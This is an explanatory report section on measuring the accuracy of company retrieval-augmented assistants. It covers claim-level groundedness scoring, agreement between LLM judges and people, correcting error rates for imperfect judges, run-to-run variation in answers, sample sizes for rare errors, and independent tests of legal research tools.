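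Most of these experiments also run a model in the researchers' own set-up, while employees use a finished product. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 on these tasks inside one commercial agent program, Claude Code, and 53 inside another, Codex. The 11-point difference came from the wrapper alone, though the tasks were longer than looking up a leave allowance.

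## Tests of the automatic graders

In Yellow.ai's study of how well models follow instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 graded all 7,800 answers. At five minutes each, a person would have needed 650 hours, and would have had to repeat the work after the next prompt change. Companies use LLM judges mainly because of the volume of answers and the cost of having people grade them. Most questions, especially those employees ask in their daily work, also have no approved answer to compare with.

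### Grading an answer claim by claim

The usual method needs only the question, the answer and the retrieved passages. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, published it as two prompts. One asks a model to turn each sentence of the answer into short statements. The other gives the model those statements with the passages, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes or no on whether the passages support each statement. The result, which Ragas calls faithfulness, is a simple share:

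groundedness = supported statements / all statements

Suppose the search returned only the old Dublin handbook and the Berlin handbook, and Niamh's assistant replied, "The Dublin office gives 16 weeks of parental leave, two fewer than Berlin. You need to apply a month in advance."

| Statement | What the passages contain | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| The Dublin office gives 16 weeks of parental leave | 16 weeks, in the 2022 handbook | Yes |
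| Dublin gives two weeks fewer than Berlin | 16 weeks and 18 weeks | Yes |
| Niamh needs to apply a month in advance | Nothing about applying | No |

The answer scores 2/3, or 67%. Without its last sentence, it would score 100% even though 16 weeks is out of date, because the judge checks answers only against the passages. If the search had returned just the main rule of the current Irish policy, the answer "20 weeks" would also score 100%, because the score doesn't penalize omissions.

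Ragas has two other scores, and neither would catch these errors. To score answer relevance, a model writes several questions that the answer would fit, and software measures how close their embeddings are to that of the real question. "The Dublin office gives 16 weeks of parental leave" fits Niamh's question very well, and Es and colleagues state that this score does not account for factual accuracy. Context relevance is the share of retrieved sentences that are needed for the answer. It would be 100% if the search returned only the old handbook's sentence.

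Catching a wrong or incomplete answer requires something to compare it with. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) splits both the system's answer and an approved answer into claims. It then measures the share of the system's claims that the approved answer supports, and the share of the approved answer's claims that the system's answer includes. If the approved answer is "20 weeks, or 10 in the first year", the answer "20 weeks" scores 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second, while "16 weeks" scores zero on both.

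Ru and colleagues tested eight RAG systems, combining two search methods with four models, on 4,162 questions from ten fields. For Llama 3 70B with embedding search, the retrieved passages supported 95.9% of claims (groundedness), but the approved answers supported only 60.6% (correctness). GPT-4 with keyword search had the lowest groundedness of the eight systems (87.9%) but the second-highest share of correct claims (61.0%), so a company choosing by groundedness would have rejected one of the most accurate systems. The gap between groundedness and correctness is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the study counted a claim as incorrect if the approved answer omitted it. Llama 3 70B also did the grading, which is a reason for caution about its own high score.

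Comparing the wording or embeddings of the answer and the approved answer is cheaper than using a judge. In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system* (August 2026), Mehta, Ojo and Curry found that embedding comparisons did best overall but failed badly when a number changed or a sentence gained a "not". The difference between "16 weeks" and "20 weeks" is a change in number of this kind.

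### Three meanings of "groundedness"

Researchers also mean different things by "grounded". A Bloomberg study counts an answer as grounded if it cites any approved source. An Adobe study, like Ragas, checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer's claims. Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research products, check whether the governing law supports the claims. For a question about leave, the equivalent of governing law is the policy now in force. The table applies the three definitions to answers that a long-serving Dublin employee might get.

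| Answer | Cites an approved source | Retrieved text supports it | Policy in force supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "26 weeks", linked to the 2022 handbook | Yes | No | No |
| "16 weeks", linked to the 2022 handbook | Yes | Yes | No |
| "20 weeks", linked to the 2026 policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An assistant that gave these three answers would be 100%, 67% or 33% grounded, depending on what is checked. The 100% figure is the easiest to produce, because ordinary software can check whether a link leads to an approved file. Checking claims against the retrieved text requires a judge, and checking them against the policy in force requires someone who knows which policy that is.

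### How well judges agree with people

Es and colleagues reported that Ragas agreed with human annotators on groundedness in 95% of cases. For each of 50 Wikipedia pages, the judge picked the more faithful of two answers, one of which ChatGPT had written without seeing the page. Telling two such answers apart is easier than finding one unsupported sentence in an otherwise good answer. Ru and colleagues tested RAGChecker on 280 pairs of answers from their eight systems. Its overall scores had a correlation of 0.62 with human preferences, compared with 0.48 for the best Ragas score and 0.70 between two human annotators. Mehta and colleagues note that the makers of several popular grading toolkits offer evidence from only one dataset, or from data they generated themselves.

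Simple agreement rates can be misleading when most answers are good. If a judge and a person each passed 90% of answers at random, they would still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With chance agreement at 82%, an automatic grader that agreed with a person on 88% of answers would have a kappa of only 0.33.

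*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) is close to company use because it tests an assistant that answers students' questions about policy. GPT-5.4 saw the same passages as the assistant and graded answers by a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, from 0 to 2. For groundedness, the judge's average was 1.67 and the human average 1.63, but kappa was only 0.40. The judge was too strict on some answers and too lenient on others, and the errors nearly cancelled out. Such a judge can estimate the average reasonably well but still be poor at finding the bad answers. For correctness, kappa was 0.14, and the judge was clearly more generous than people, with an average of 1.44 against 1.24.

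Other judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model and two of the paper's authors graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes against official answers. The model agreed with the people on 88.3% of answers, a kappa of about 0.74. It failed 10.8% of all answers when the people had passed them, and passed only 0.9% when the people had failed them. It tended to reject answers that were true but short on detail. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims, out of 102, that a human annotator considered supported, probably because it had a strict category for overstatement.

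Judges also make mistakes about abstention. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini grade 100 of its own replies to unanswerable questions, and its grades matched a person's on 84. In 10 of the other 16, the judge marked the reply as declining to answer but the person did not. A company relying on this judge would slightly overestimate how often its assistant declines to answer such questions.

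Earlier work cited by Es and colleagues found that the order in which a judge sees two answers can change which one it picks. Judges may also favour longer answers. *AppellateGen* (2026) had four legal experts review 50 graded cases, partly to check for this. Kappa was 0.45 on one yes-or-no question, and correlations on four other qualities ran from 0.45 to 0.77. The paper calls the kappa "substantial", though it is moderate on the usual scale. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared open models with one expert on 30 documents. The models' agreement with the expert was fair at best, and they often disagreed with one another on the same document.

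Agreement between automatic judges is weaker evidence of accurate grading than agreement with people. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, judge models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were unanimous on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. This makes random grading errors unlikely, but all three models would mark "16 weeks" correct if that was the approved answer, even if it was out of date.

Experts disagree with one another, so a judge can't be expected to match all of them. Four 2026 studies measured both agreement among experts and agreement between experts and a judge. Three were studies of scientific work: *InsightPro*, *The Alien Space of Science* and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* The fourth, *BADGER* (Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues), was a study by the analytics company Merkle of 150 database queries from its clients.

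| Study | What people and software graded | Software and people | People and one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InsightPro* | 72 research ideas | Correlation 0.59 | Correlation 0.57 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Pairs of research reports | 68% agreement | 58% agreement |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Proposed scientific laws | κ 0.77 to 0.84 | κ 0.62 to 0.91 |
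| Serrao and colleagues | Database queries | κ 0.72 | κ 0.75 |

The judge in *InsightPro* was GPT-6 Astra, and a weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored only 0.43. So the strongest current judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. That is a modest result when two experts agree only 58% of the time, and it doesn't transfer to questions about company policy, which usually have one right answer. The comparison can also favour the judge. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) found that a judge matched the average of 16 experts better than pairs of experts matched each other, but an average is easier to match because it removes much of the individual experts' noise.

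In the grader built by Serrao and colleagues, an LLM only works out which columns in two result tables correspond, and ordinary code then compares the values. Six other automatic methods had kappas 0.32 to 0.50 lower than this grader. Merkle was testing its own tool, but limiting the LLM's role in this way is sensible for any answer that code can check.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a company knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the total. The judge's flags come from bad answers it detects and good answers it flags by mistake:

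flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The correction works only if the judge is more likely to flag a bad answer than a good one.

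In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 answers (2%) are bad. The judge flags 16 of the bad answers (80%) and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 good ones (5%). That makes 65 flagged answers, or 6.5% of the total, and only about a quarter of them are bad. A dashboard that used this raw figure would show more than three times the true error rate. The formula recovers the 2% if the company knows the false alarm rate exactly.

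| False alarm rate the company assumes | Calculation | Estimated share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | (6.5 − 4) / (80 − 4) | 3.3% |
| 5% | (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) | 2.0% |
| 6% | (6.5 − 6) / (80 − 6) | 0.7% |

A two-point change in the assumed false alarm rate changes the estimate almost fivefold, and at 7% the formula gives a negative number. Measuring a 5% false alarm rate to within one point takes about 1,800 good answers graded by hand. If people instead graded 1,800 randomly chosen answers, they would measure the 2% error rate directly to within about 0.7 points, which is better than the corrected estimate. When errors are this rare, a judge like this one is more useful for choosing which answers people should read than for estimating the error rate. One in four flagged answers is bad, compared with one in fifty overall, but reviewers who read only the flagged answers would miss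 4 of the 20 bad ones.

Published studies have the same limit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to find similar pairs of review comments. Against human labels, the model caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 others, a false alarm rate of 3.2%. Whenever it flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the researchers set their corrected estimate of the share of similar pairs to zero. Because that cutoff is based on only three errors, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

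Even when errors are common, the raw score can mislead. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* failed 37.9% of answers, while people failed 28.0%. If its error rates stayed the same, an assistant with 5% bad answers would appear to have 19%. Judges also make the differences between systems look smaller. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. It would give a system that is right 60% of the time a score of 66%, and one that is right 90% of the time a score of 84%, so a gap of 30 points would look like 18.

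A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, so a company comparing two models would have to hand-grade a sample of answers from each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a study from the job-search company Indeed, measures a judge's quality as its detection rate minus its false alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, its quality was 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one such comparison, applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

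*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) uses another correction, prediction-powered inference, which needs about 150 human labels. The judge grades the labelled answers and a much larger unlabelled set. Software compares the judge's grades with the human ones on the labelled answers and adjusts the overall score for the difference. In Fiedler's simulations, the method was more stable than the formula when the judge was weak. It is still not precise enough for rare errors. On one dataset, ARES estimated the rate of hallucinated answers to within 2.5 percentage points, a margin larger than the 2% rate in the example. The paper's main test used mock systems that were right 70% to 90% of the time.

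### Test questions written by models

Models write many of the test questions as well. Red Hat offers a pipeline that picks topics from a document, writes questions and rewords them to sound like a user's. It then writes answers from the document, discards pairs the document doesn't support, and saves the passage that contains each answer. Red Hat argues that fixed test sets go out of date almost immediately because company documents keep changing, whereas software can write a new set after each change. This helps only if the documents are current. If the collection still includes the 2022 handbook, a model can write a question from it with the approved answer "16 weeks", and an assistant that gives the current answer, "20 weeks", will be marked wrong.

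Every question written this way has an answer in the files, so *RAGalyst* (2025) leaves missing content out of its list of possible failures. Such a test set can't show whether an assistant declines to answer when it should, unless someone adds questions that the files don't answer.

Filtering also removes difficult questions. ARES keeps a model-written question only if a search for it returns the source passage first. If a model wrote Niamh's question from the main rule of the Irish policy, the filter would delete it, because that rule came third in the embedding search. The search would then be tested only on questions for which a search had already ranked the right passage first.

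The choice of question generator can matter more than the choice of product. *RAGProbe* (2024) tested five open-source RAG systems on questions from an existing generator, then on questions from its own generator, which was designed to expose faults.

| System | Failures, existing generator | Failures, RAGProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Verba | 19% | 45% |
| Danswer | 21% | 55% |
| Quivr | 37% | 45% |
| Ragflow | 45% | 63% |
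| Rag-stack | 71% | 83% |

Danswer beat Quivr by 16 points on one set and lost by 10 on the other. On one dataset, 87% of the existing generator's questions and 90% of RAGProbe's were valid, so some apparent failures were probably faults in the questions. *RAG-TESTER* (2026), a newer and much larger test, recorded 21,633 failures (30%) in 72,000 runs on questions from 60 PDFs. Because the test is meant to provoke failures, that rate depends as much on how hard the questions are as on how good the systems are, and it doesn't estimate how often staff would get a wrong answer.

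### Where "83% of failures are invisible" comes from

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, states that current metrics miss 83% of production failures. The figure is an estimate, not a count of errors in working systems. Guo listed 12 types of failure from more than 150 papers, assigned each a frequency, and estimated how much of each type three academic toolkits (Ragas, ARES and RGB) detect. The thesis puts overall detection at 17.1%.

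Multiplying the thesis's failure frequencies by its detection rates gives 19.6% detected, so the undetected share should be about 80%. Guo calls the 83% an upper bound and prefers "over 80%" elsewhere. The bigger problem is that the frequencies come from the literature rather than from the logs of a sample of companies. In addition, 48.1% of the total consists of failure types that none of the three toolkits is meant to measure, such as an answer in the wrong format, which the wrapper's own checks can often catch. The 83% figure is therefore weak evidence about how many failures companies miss.

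Guo's direct tests are more informative. Ragas, with a pass mark of 0.7, flagged only 36.8% of 400 answers that experts had confirmed were unfaithful to their sources. The pass mark may explain some of the misses, since an answer with one invented claim in five scores 0.8 and passes.

In another test, answers to 500 questions had an average Ragas groundedness score of 0.88. The average fell to 0.71 when Guo replaced the top search result with a worse document, and to 0.74 when a weaker model wrote the answers from the original passages. Because the two drops were similar, a lower score isn't enough to tell whether the search or the model needs fixing. Guo then asked 32 practitioners to find two faults planted in a RAG system. Nine of the 11 who had separate scores for each stage found both, compared with 3 of the 11 who had Ragas scores and 4 of the 10 who had no scores.

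## Repeated runs and the number of tests a rare error needs

Most of the tests described so far grade one answer per question. The assistant may answer the same question differently another time, so one answer can't show how often it would be right. An assistant that gets a perfect score on a modest test set may also still make a fair number of errors in use.

### Why the same question gets different answers

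Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token at random, weighted by probability. The probabilities come from scores that the model gives to the possible tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the scores count:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score / temperature)

Suppose Niamh's prompt contains the 2022 handbook and the current policy, without dates, and the model gives "20" a score of 2 and "16" a score of 1. The assistant answers 16 weeks 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 12% of the time at 0.5. At 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the answer should always be 20.

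In practice, answers vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He, traces most of this variation to changes in server load. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, which depends on load, can change that order. The same prompt then gets slightly different token scores, which can change the token chosen when two are almost tied.

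The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless, but a program that compares replies word for word would report it. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

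A company that runs its own model can adopt this fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. A company that rents a model depends on the provider to adopt the fix and may not control the temperature. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, don't let users set the temperature. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but ignores it, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

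When a model also decides what to search for, its searches can vary between runs too. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) put 20 questions to three systems, three times each, at temperature 0. The system that used plain embedding search got the same grade all three times on every question. Grades changed between runs on two questions for the system that searched a knowledge graph, and on seven for the system in which the model wrote a database query. Twenty questions is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because embedding search normally returns the same passages for the same question, while a model can write a different query each time.

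Answers can vary between runs even when the retrieved documents are the same. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) sent 400 general-knowledge questions to DeepSeek-V4-Flash twice with identical documents. About 75% of the repeated answers differed in wording, and 10.9% differed in meaning. When they expanded the searchable collection from one section to seven, answers from before and after the expansion differed in meaning 21.1% of the time, so about half of the apparent effect was ordinary run-to-run variation. A company that compares only one answer from before an update with one from after it will wrongly attribute this variation to the update.

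### Ten runs of every question at Adobe

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, measured this variation in an assistant that their employer, Adobe, has deployed to answer questions from product documentation. The assistant is agentic, and its model also chooses how many searches to run at once. The researchers paired each of 739 questions with one documentation page that answers it, then asked every question ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings.

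| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved the right page | 61.5% |
| Questions for which at least one of the ten runs retrieved it | 69.4% |
| Questions for which all ten runs retrieved it | 50.9% |

Gupta and colleagues call the last two figures the any-run and every-run rates. Both depend on the list of right pages, so a run that answers correctly from a page not on the list still counts as a miss.

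The answers varied as well. Each question had ten answers, which make 45 pairs, and an LLM judge found that about 24% of all pairs (8,092 of 33,255) didn't convey the same answer. Gupta and colleagues put more weight on the average similarity in meaning, which was 0.90 out of 1, and take it as a sign that repeated runs usually agree. The 24% is probably a better guide to what users would notice, because the similarity score compares embeddings, which are poor at detecting a changed number.

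For each pair that differed, the researchers compared the logs and recorded the first step at which the two runs did something different.

| First difference between the runs | Share of the 8,092 pairs |
|---|---|
| Number, type or content of searches | 43.9% |
| Final answer only, after matching searches | 18.0% |
| The model's written reasoning | 17.0% |
| One run took extra steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
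| Other | 3.0% |

In 20.1% of the pairs, the first difference was the number of searches launched at the start. For a question about administration and usage reports, for example, one run started with four searches and another with three. Gupta and colleagues conclude that search planning is the main cause of inconsistency, but the first difference between two runs need not be the one that changed the answer. They set aside the pairs whose answers agreed and do not report how often those runs also began with different searches. If that happened just as often, the number of searches would have little to do with the answers. Fixing the number of searches and repeating the test would settle the question, but they leave that to future work.

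In 185 of the pairs that differed only in the final answer, the two answers contradicted each other. According to one answer, users cannot reset a production sandbox (a type of separate workspace), but according to another, they can, with caution. Adobe's staff could not have spotted these contradictions from the search logs, because the searches matched.

The researchers also tested a version that searches once and then answers. GPT-4o judged both versions.

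| Measure | Single search | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Right page retrieved | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Claims judged correct | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Claims supported by the retrieved documents | 95.7% | 82.9% |
| Comprehensiveness | 74.4% | 97.0% |

The agentic version covered much more of what each question asked, but about 17% of its claims lacked support, four times the share for the single search. It found the right page no more often, and in 89.8% of the runs that did find it, the model kept searching. These quality scores are less certain than the hit rates because nobody checked GPT-4o's grades against human ones. Judges sometimes favour longer answers, which could explain part of the gain in coverage. GPT-4o may also have missed support for some claims because several searches return more text to check.

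### Stable and unstable questions

The hit rates show how the failures are spread. If every question had the same independent 61.5% chance in each run, the shares that succeeded ten times out of ten and at least once would be:

every run: 0.615¹⁰ ≈ 0.8%

at least one run: 1 − 0.385¹⁰ ≈ 99.99%

The assistant found the right page in every run for 50.9% of the questions (about 376) and in at least one run for 69.4%, so the questions must differ greatly from one another. It never found the page for about 226. The remaining 137, or 18.5%, were unstable. The average success rate across all questions was 61.5%, so the assistant found the page for the unstable questions in an average of (61.5 − 50.9) / 18.5 = 57% of runs.

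Some of the 376 questions that succeeded in all ten runs are probably less reliable than that result suggests, because a question with a 95% chance of success per run has about a 60% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

A company that looks only at the overall score will hardly notice the unstable questions. If Adobe ran the whole test set twice, up to about 70 of the 739 questions would switch between found and missed. Because they would switch in both directions, the overall hit rate would typically move by only about one point. Retrying may fix an unstable question, but it won't help with the 226 that failed every time, for which the page may be missing from the index or badly split.

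Rabanser and colleagues turn this kind of stability into a score. If a system succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures in five runs score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two agent benchmarks, one of them in customer service, and ran each model five times on each task. Consistency stayed low even for recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and small models often matched or beat large ones. The customer-service benchmark had only 26 tasks, all longer than looking up a leave allowance.

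### Single tries against consistent answers in the newest models

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, with no search or other tools. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all right is:

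C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

One miss in six tries therefore cuts a question's score from 1 to 1/3. The strictest measure multiplies the scores of the four variants, which amounts to requiring 16 right answers out of 16. The last column of the table raises the one-try score to the 16th power to show the score we would expect if errors occurred at random.

| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Four variants, four tries each | The same, if errors were random |
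|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

Errors cluster on certain questions, as they did at Adobe. Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question again barely lowers its score, while requiring it to get all four variants right lowers the score by five points. Among the 12 best models, most of the groups with any failure had failures on only one variant. An assistant that answers Niamh correctly ten times in a row may still give a wrong answer to a colleague who words the question a little differently.

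The scores themselves don't apply to a company assistant, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, and 58% of them include a picture. Misread pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers. On the groups without pictures, the nine best models got everything right 83% to 97% of the time.

### Asking three times before answering

A wrapper can use disagreement between runs as a warning. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Aman Mehta (2026) of the data company Snowflake ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required facts from more than one passage. GPT-5 got 79.6% right in a single run. If the system answered only when three runs agreed, it answered 55.2% of the questions and got 88.1% of those right. Per 100 questions, this cut wrong answers from about 20 to 7 but also cut right answers from about 80 to 49, and a company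 using this method would pay for three runs per question.

The method worked about as well for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B but barely helped Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%. Taking the majority answer of three runs added at most two percentage points. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of the questions produced consistent behaviour but a wrong answer, and repeated runs can't catch these errors.

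### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer with probability p. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommended the rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who reported operations with no complications. A company that finds no errors in 300 tests can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%, but if it ran only 50 tests, it can claim only that the rate is under 6%.

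| Claim | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error | Hours to grade the clean tests by hand, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 300 | 470 | 25 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 250 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 2,500 |

Grading the roughly 30,000 answers needed to support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 10,000 would take one person more than a working year. An LLM judge could do it faster, but if it wrongly failed 5% of good answers, it would flag about 1,500 of them. An assistant's true error rate also has to be well below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the limit is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, the assistant has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tests without an error. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

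Measuring a very low rate takes even more tests than ruling out a higher one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million tests.

The n in the formula counts independent tests, so asking 30 questions ten times each doesn't make 300. If errors recur on the same questions, the upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors is 3/30, or 10%. Repeats added little precision to the average in Adobe's data. Treating the 7,390 runs as separate tests would give the 61.5% hit rate a margin of error of 1.1 points either way. Accounting for the ten runs that share each question raises the margin to at least 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for asking each question once. Repeats help find unstable questions, but a company that wants to know its error rate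 is better off spending its budget on new questions.

The same correction applies when several test questions come from one document. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error.

Comparing two versions of a system also takes many runs if the difference between them is small. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that, for a set of 500 programming tasks, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole set and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

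### Why the tests must resemble real questions

The 3/n rule applies only to questions like the ones in the test. Suppose 5% of the questions that staff ask depend on an exception, such as the shorter leave for new employees, and the assistant gets 40% of those wrong and everything else right. Its true error rate is 2%. If a company tests it on 300 questions drawn at random from real use, the chance of finding no errors is about 0.2%. If the company instead writes 300 questions from the main rules of its policies and leaves out the exceptions, every answer will be right, and the company will wrongly conclude from the 3/n rule that the error rate is under 1%.

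Drawing more test questions from the weak spots is still a good idea, as long as the company weights the results by how common those questions are in real use. If it tests 300 questions about exceptions and the assistant gets 120 wrong, the error rate on exceptions is 40%. Exceptions make up only 5% of real questions, so they add 2 percentage points to the overall error rate.

Kim and colleagues automated this approach on school maths problems whose names and numbers could be changed. Failures were concentrated on a few inputs. In one problem, 82% of the errors by the open model gpt-oss-20b came when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their software learned which inputs tended to fail, tested those more often and gave each of those results less weight to compensate, which cut the number of model calls by a factor of up to 156. The researchers knew exactly how common each input was because they had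 generated the problems themselves, whereas a company has to estimate the 5% from records of what its staff ask.

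## Independent tests of products on sale

A company that buys a finished assistant needs to know how often the product is wrong, but usually the only figure it can get comes from the seller. The best independent evidence comes from law, because researchers checked two large vendors' claims.

### 202 legal questions entered by hand

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, and LexisNexis have long dominated legal research in the United States. Between October 2023 and January 2024, both launched assistants that search their collections before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in its Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

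Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these products in *Hallucination-Free?*. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guidance that the company's lawyers wrote. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without document retrieval.

The researchers registered 202 questions with an outside body on 22 March 2024, when they had run only one of them. This stopped them from choosing questions based on which ones the tools got wrong.

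| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Questions from practice papers for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |

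The researchers pasted each question into a new conversation, testing most of the tools in March and April 2024 and Westlaw's in late May. One of three graders with legal expertise assessed each answer. A fourth regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85.4% of them, a kappa of 0.77.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. A source counted as support only if it was law in force. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the point or gave no sources. An answer was accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, even if it covered only part of the question.

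| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The ranking changes in the last column, which is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI both hallucinated on 17% of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a usable answer, and nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools gave a direct answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

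Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw's had more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination. On that rough assumption, length explains a little under half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%.

With 202 questions, the 95% margin is about 5 points either way on Lexis+ AI's rate of 17% and 6.5 points on the 33% rate of Westlaw's tool. Lexis+ AI's true rate on questions like these could be anywhere from 12% to 22%, but its lead over Westlaw's tool is too large to be due to chance. The margin is much wider for a single group of questions, and can reach 21 points for the 22 false-premise questions.

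### Real links to the wrong law

Checking that the cited case exists would miss many of the errors. In an answer about police searches of cars, Lexis+ AI described the rule from a California case, Arturo D., as current law, and cited People v. Lopez, the later case that overturned it. Lopez is real and on the right subject, so a lawyer would notice the mistake only by reading it. An assistant that gives Niamh 16 weeks from the 2022 handbook makes a similar error, but the Lexis+ AI error was worse because the answer cited the document that had replaced the old rule.

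In another example from the study, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. This example comes from a trial run and isn't counted in the percentages.

The researchers also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It offered Luther v. Locke, a real but obscure 2010 order by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues think the embedding search caused this, because the order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words and the plaintiff's surname is Luther. An embedding search returns the nearest text even when nothing relevant exists. The model then based its answer on that text instead of replying that it could find no such judge.

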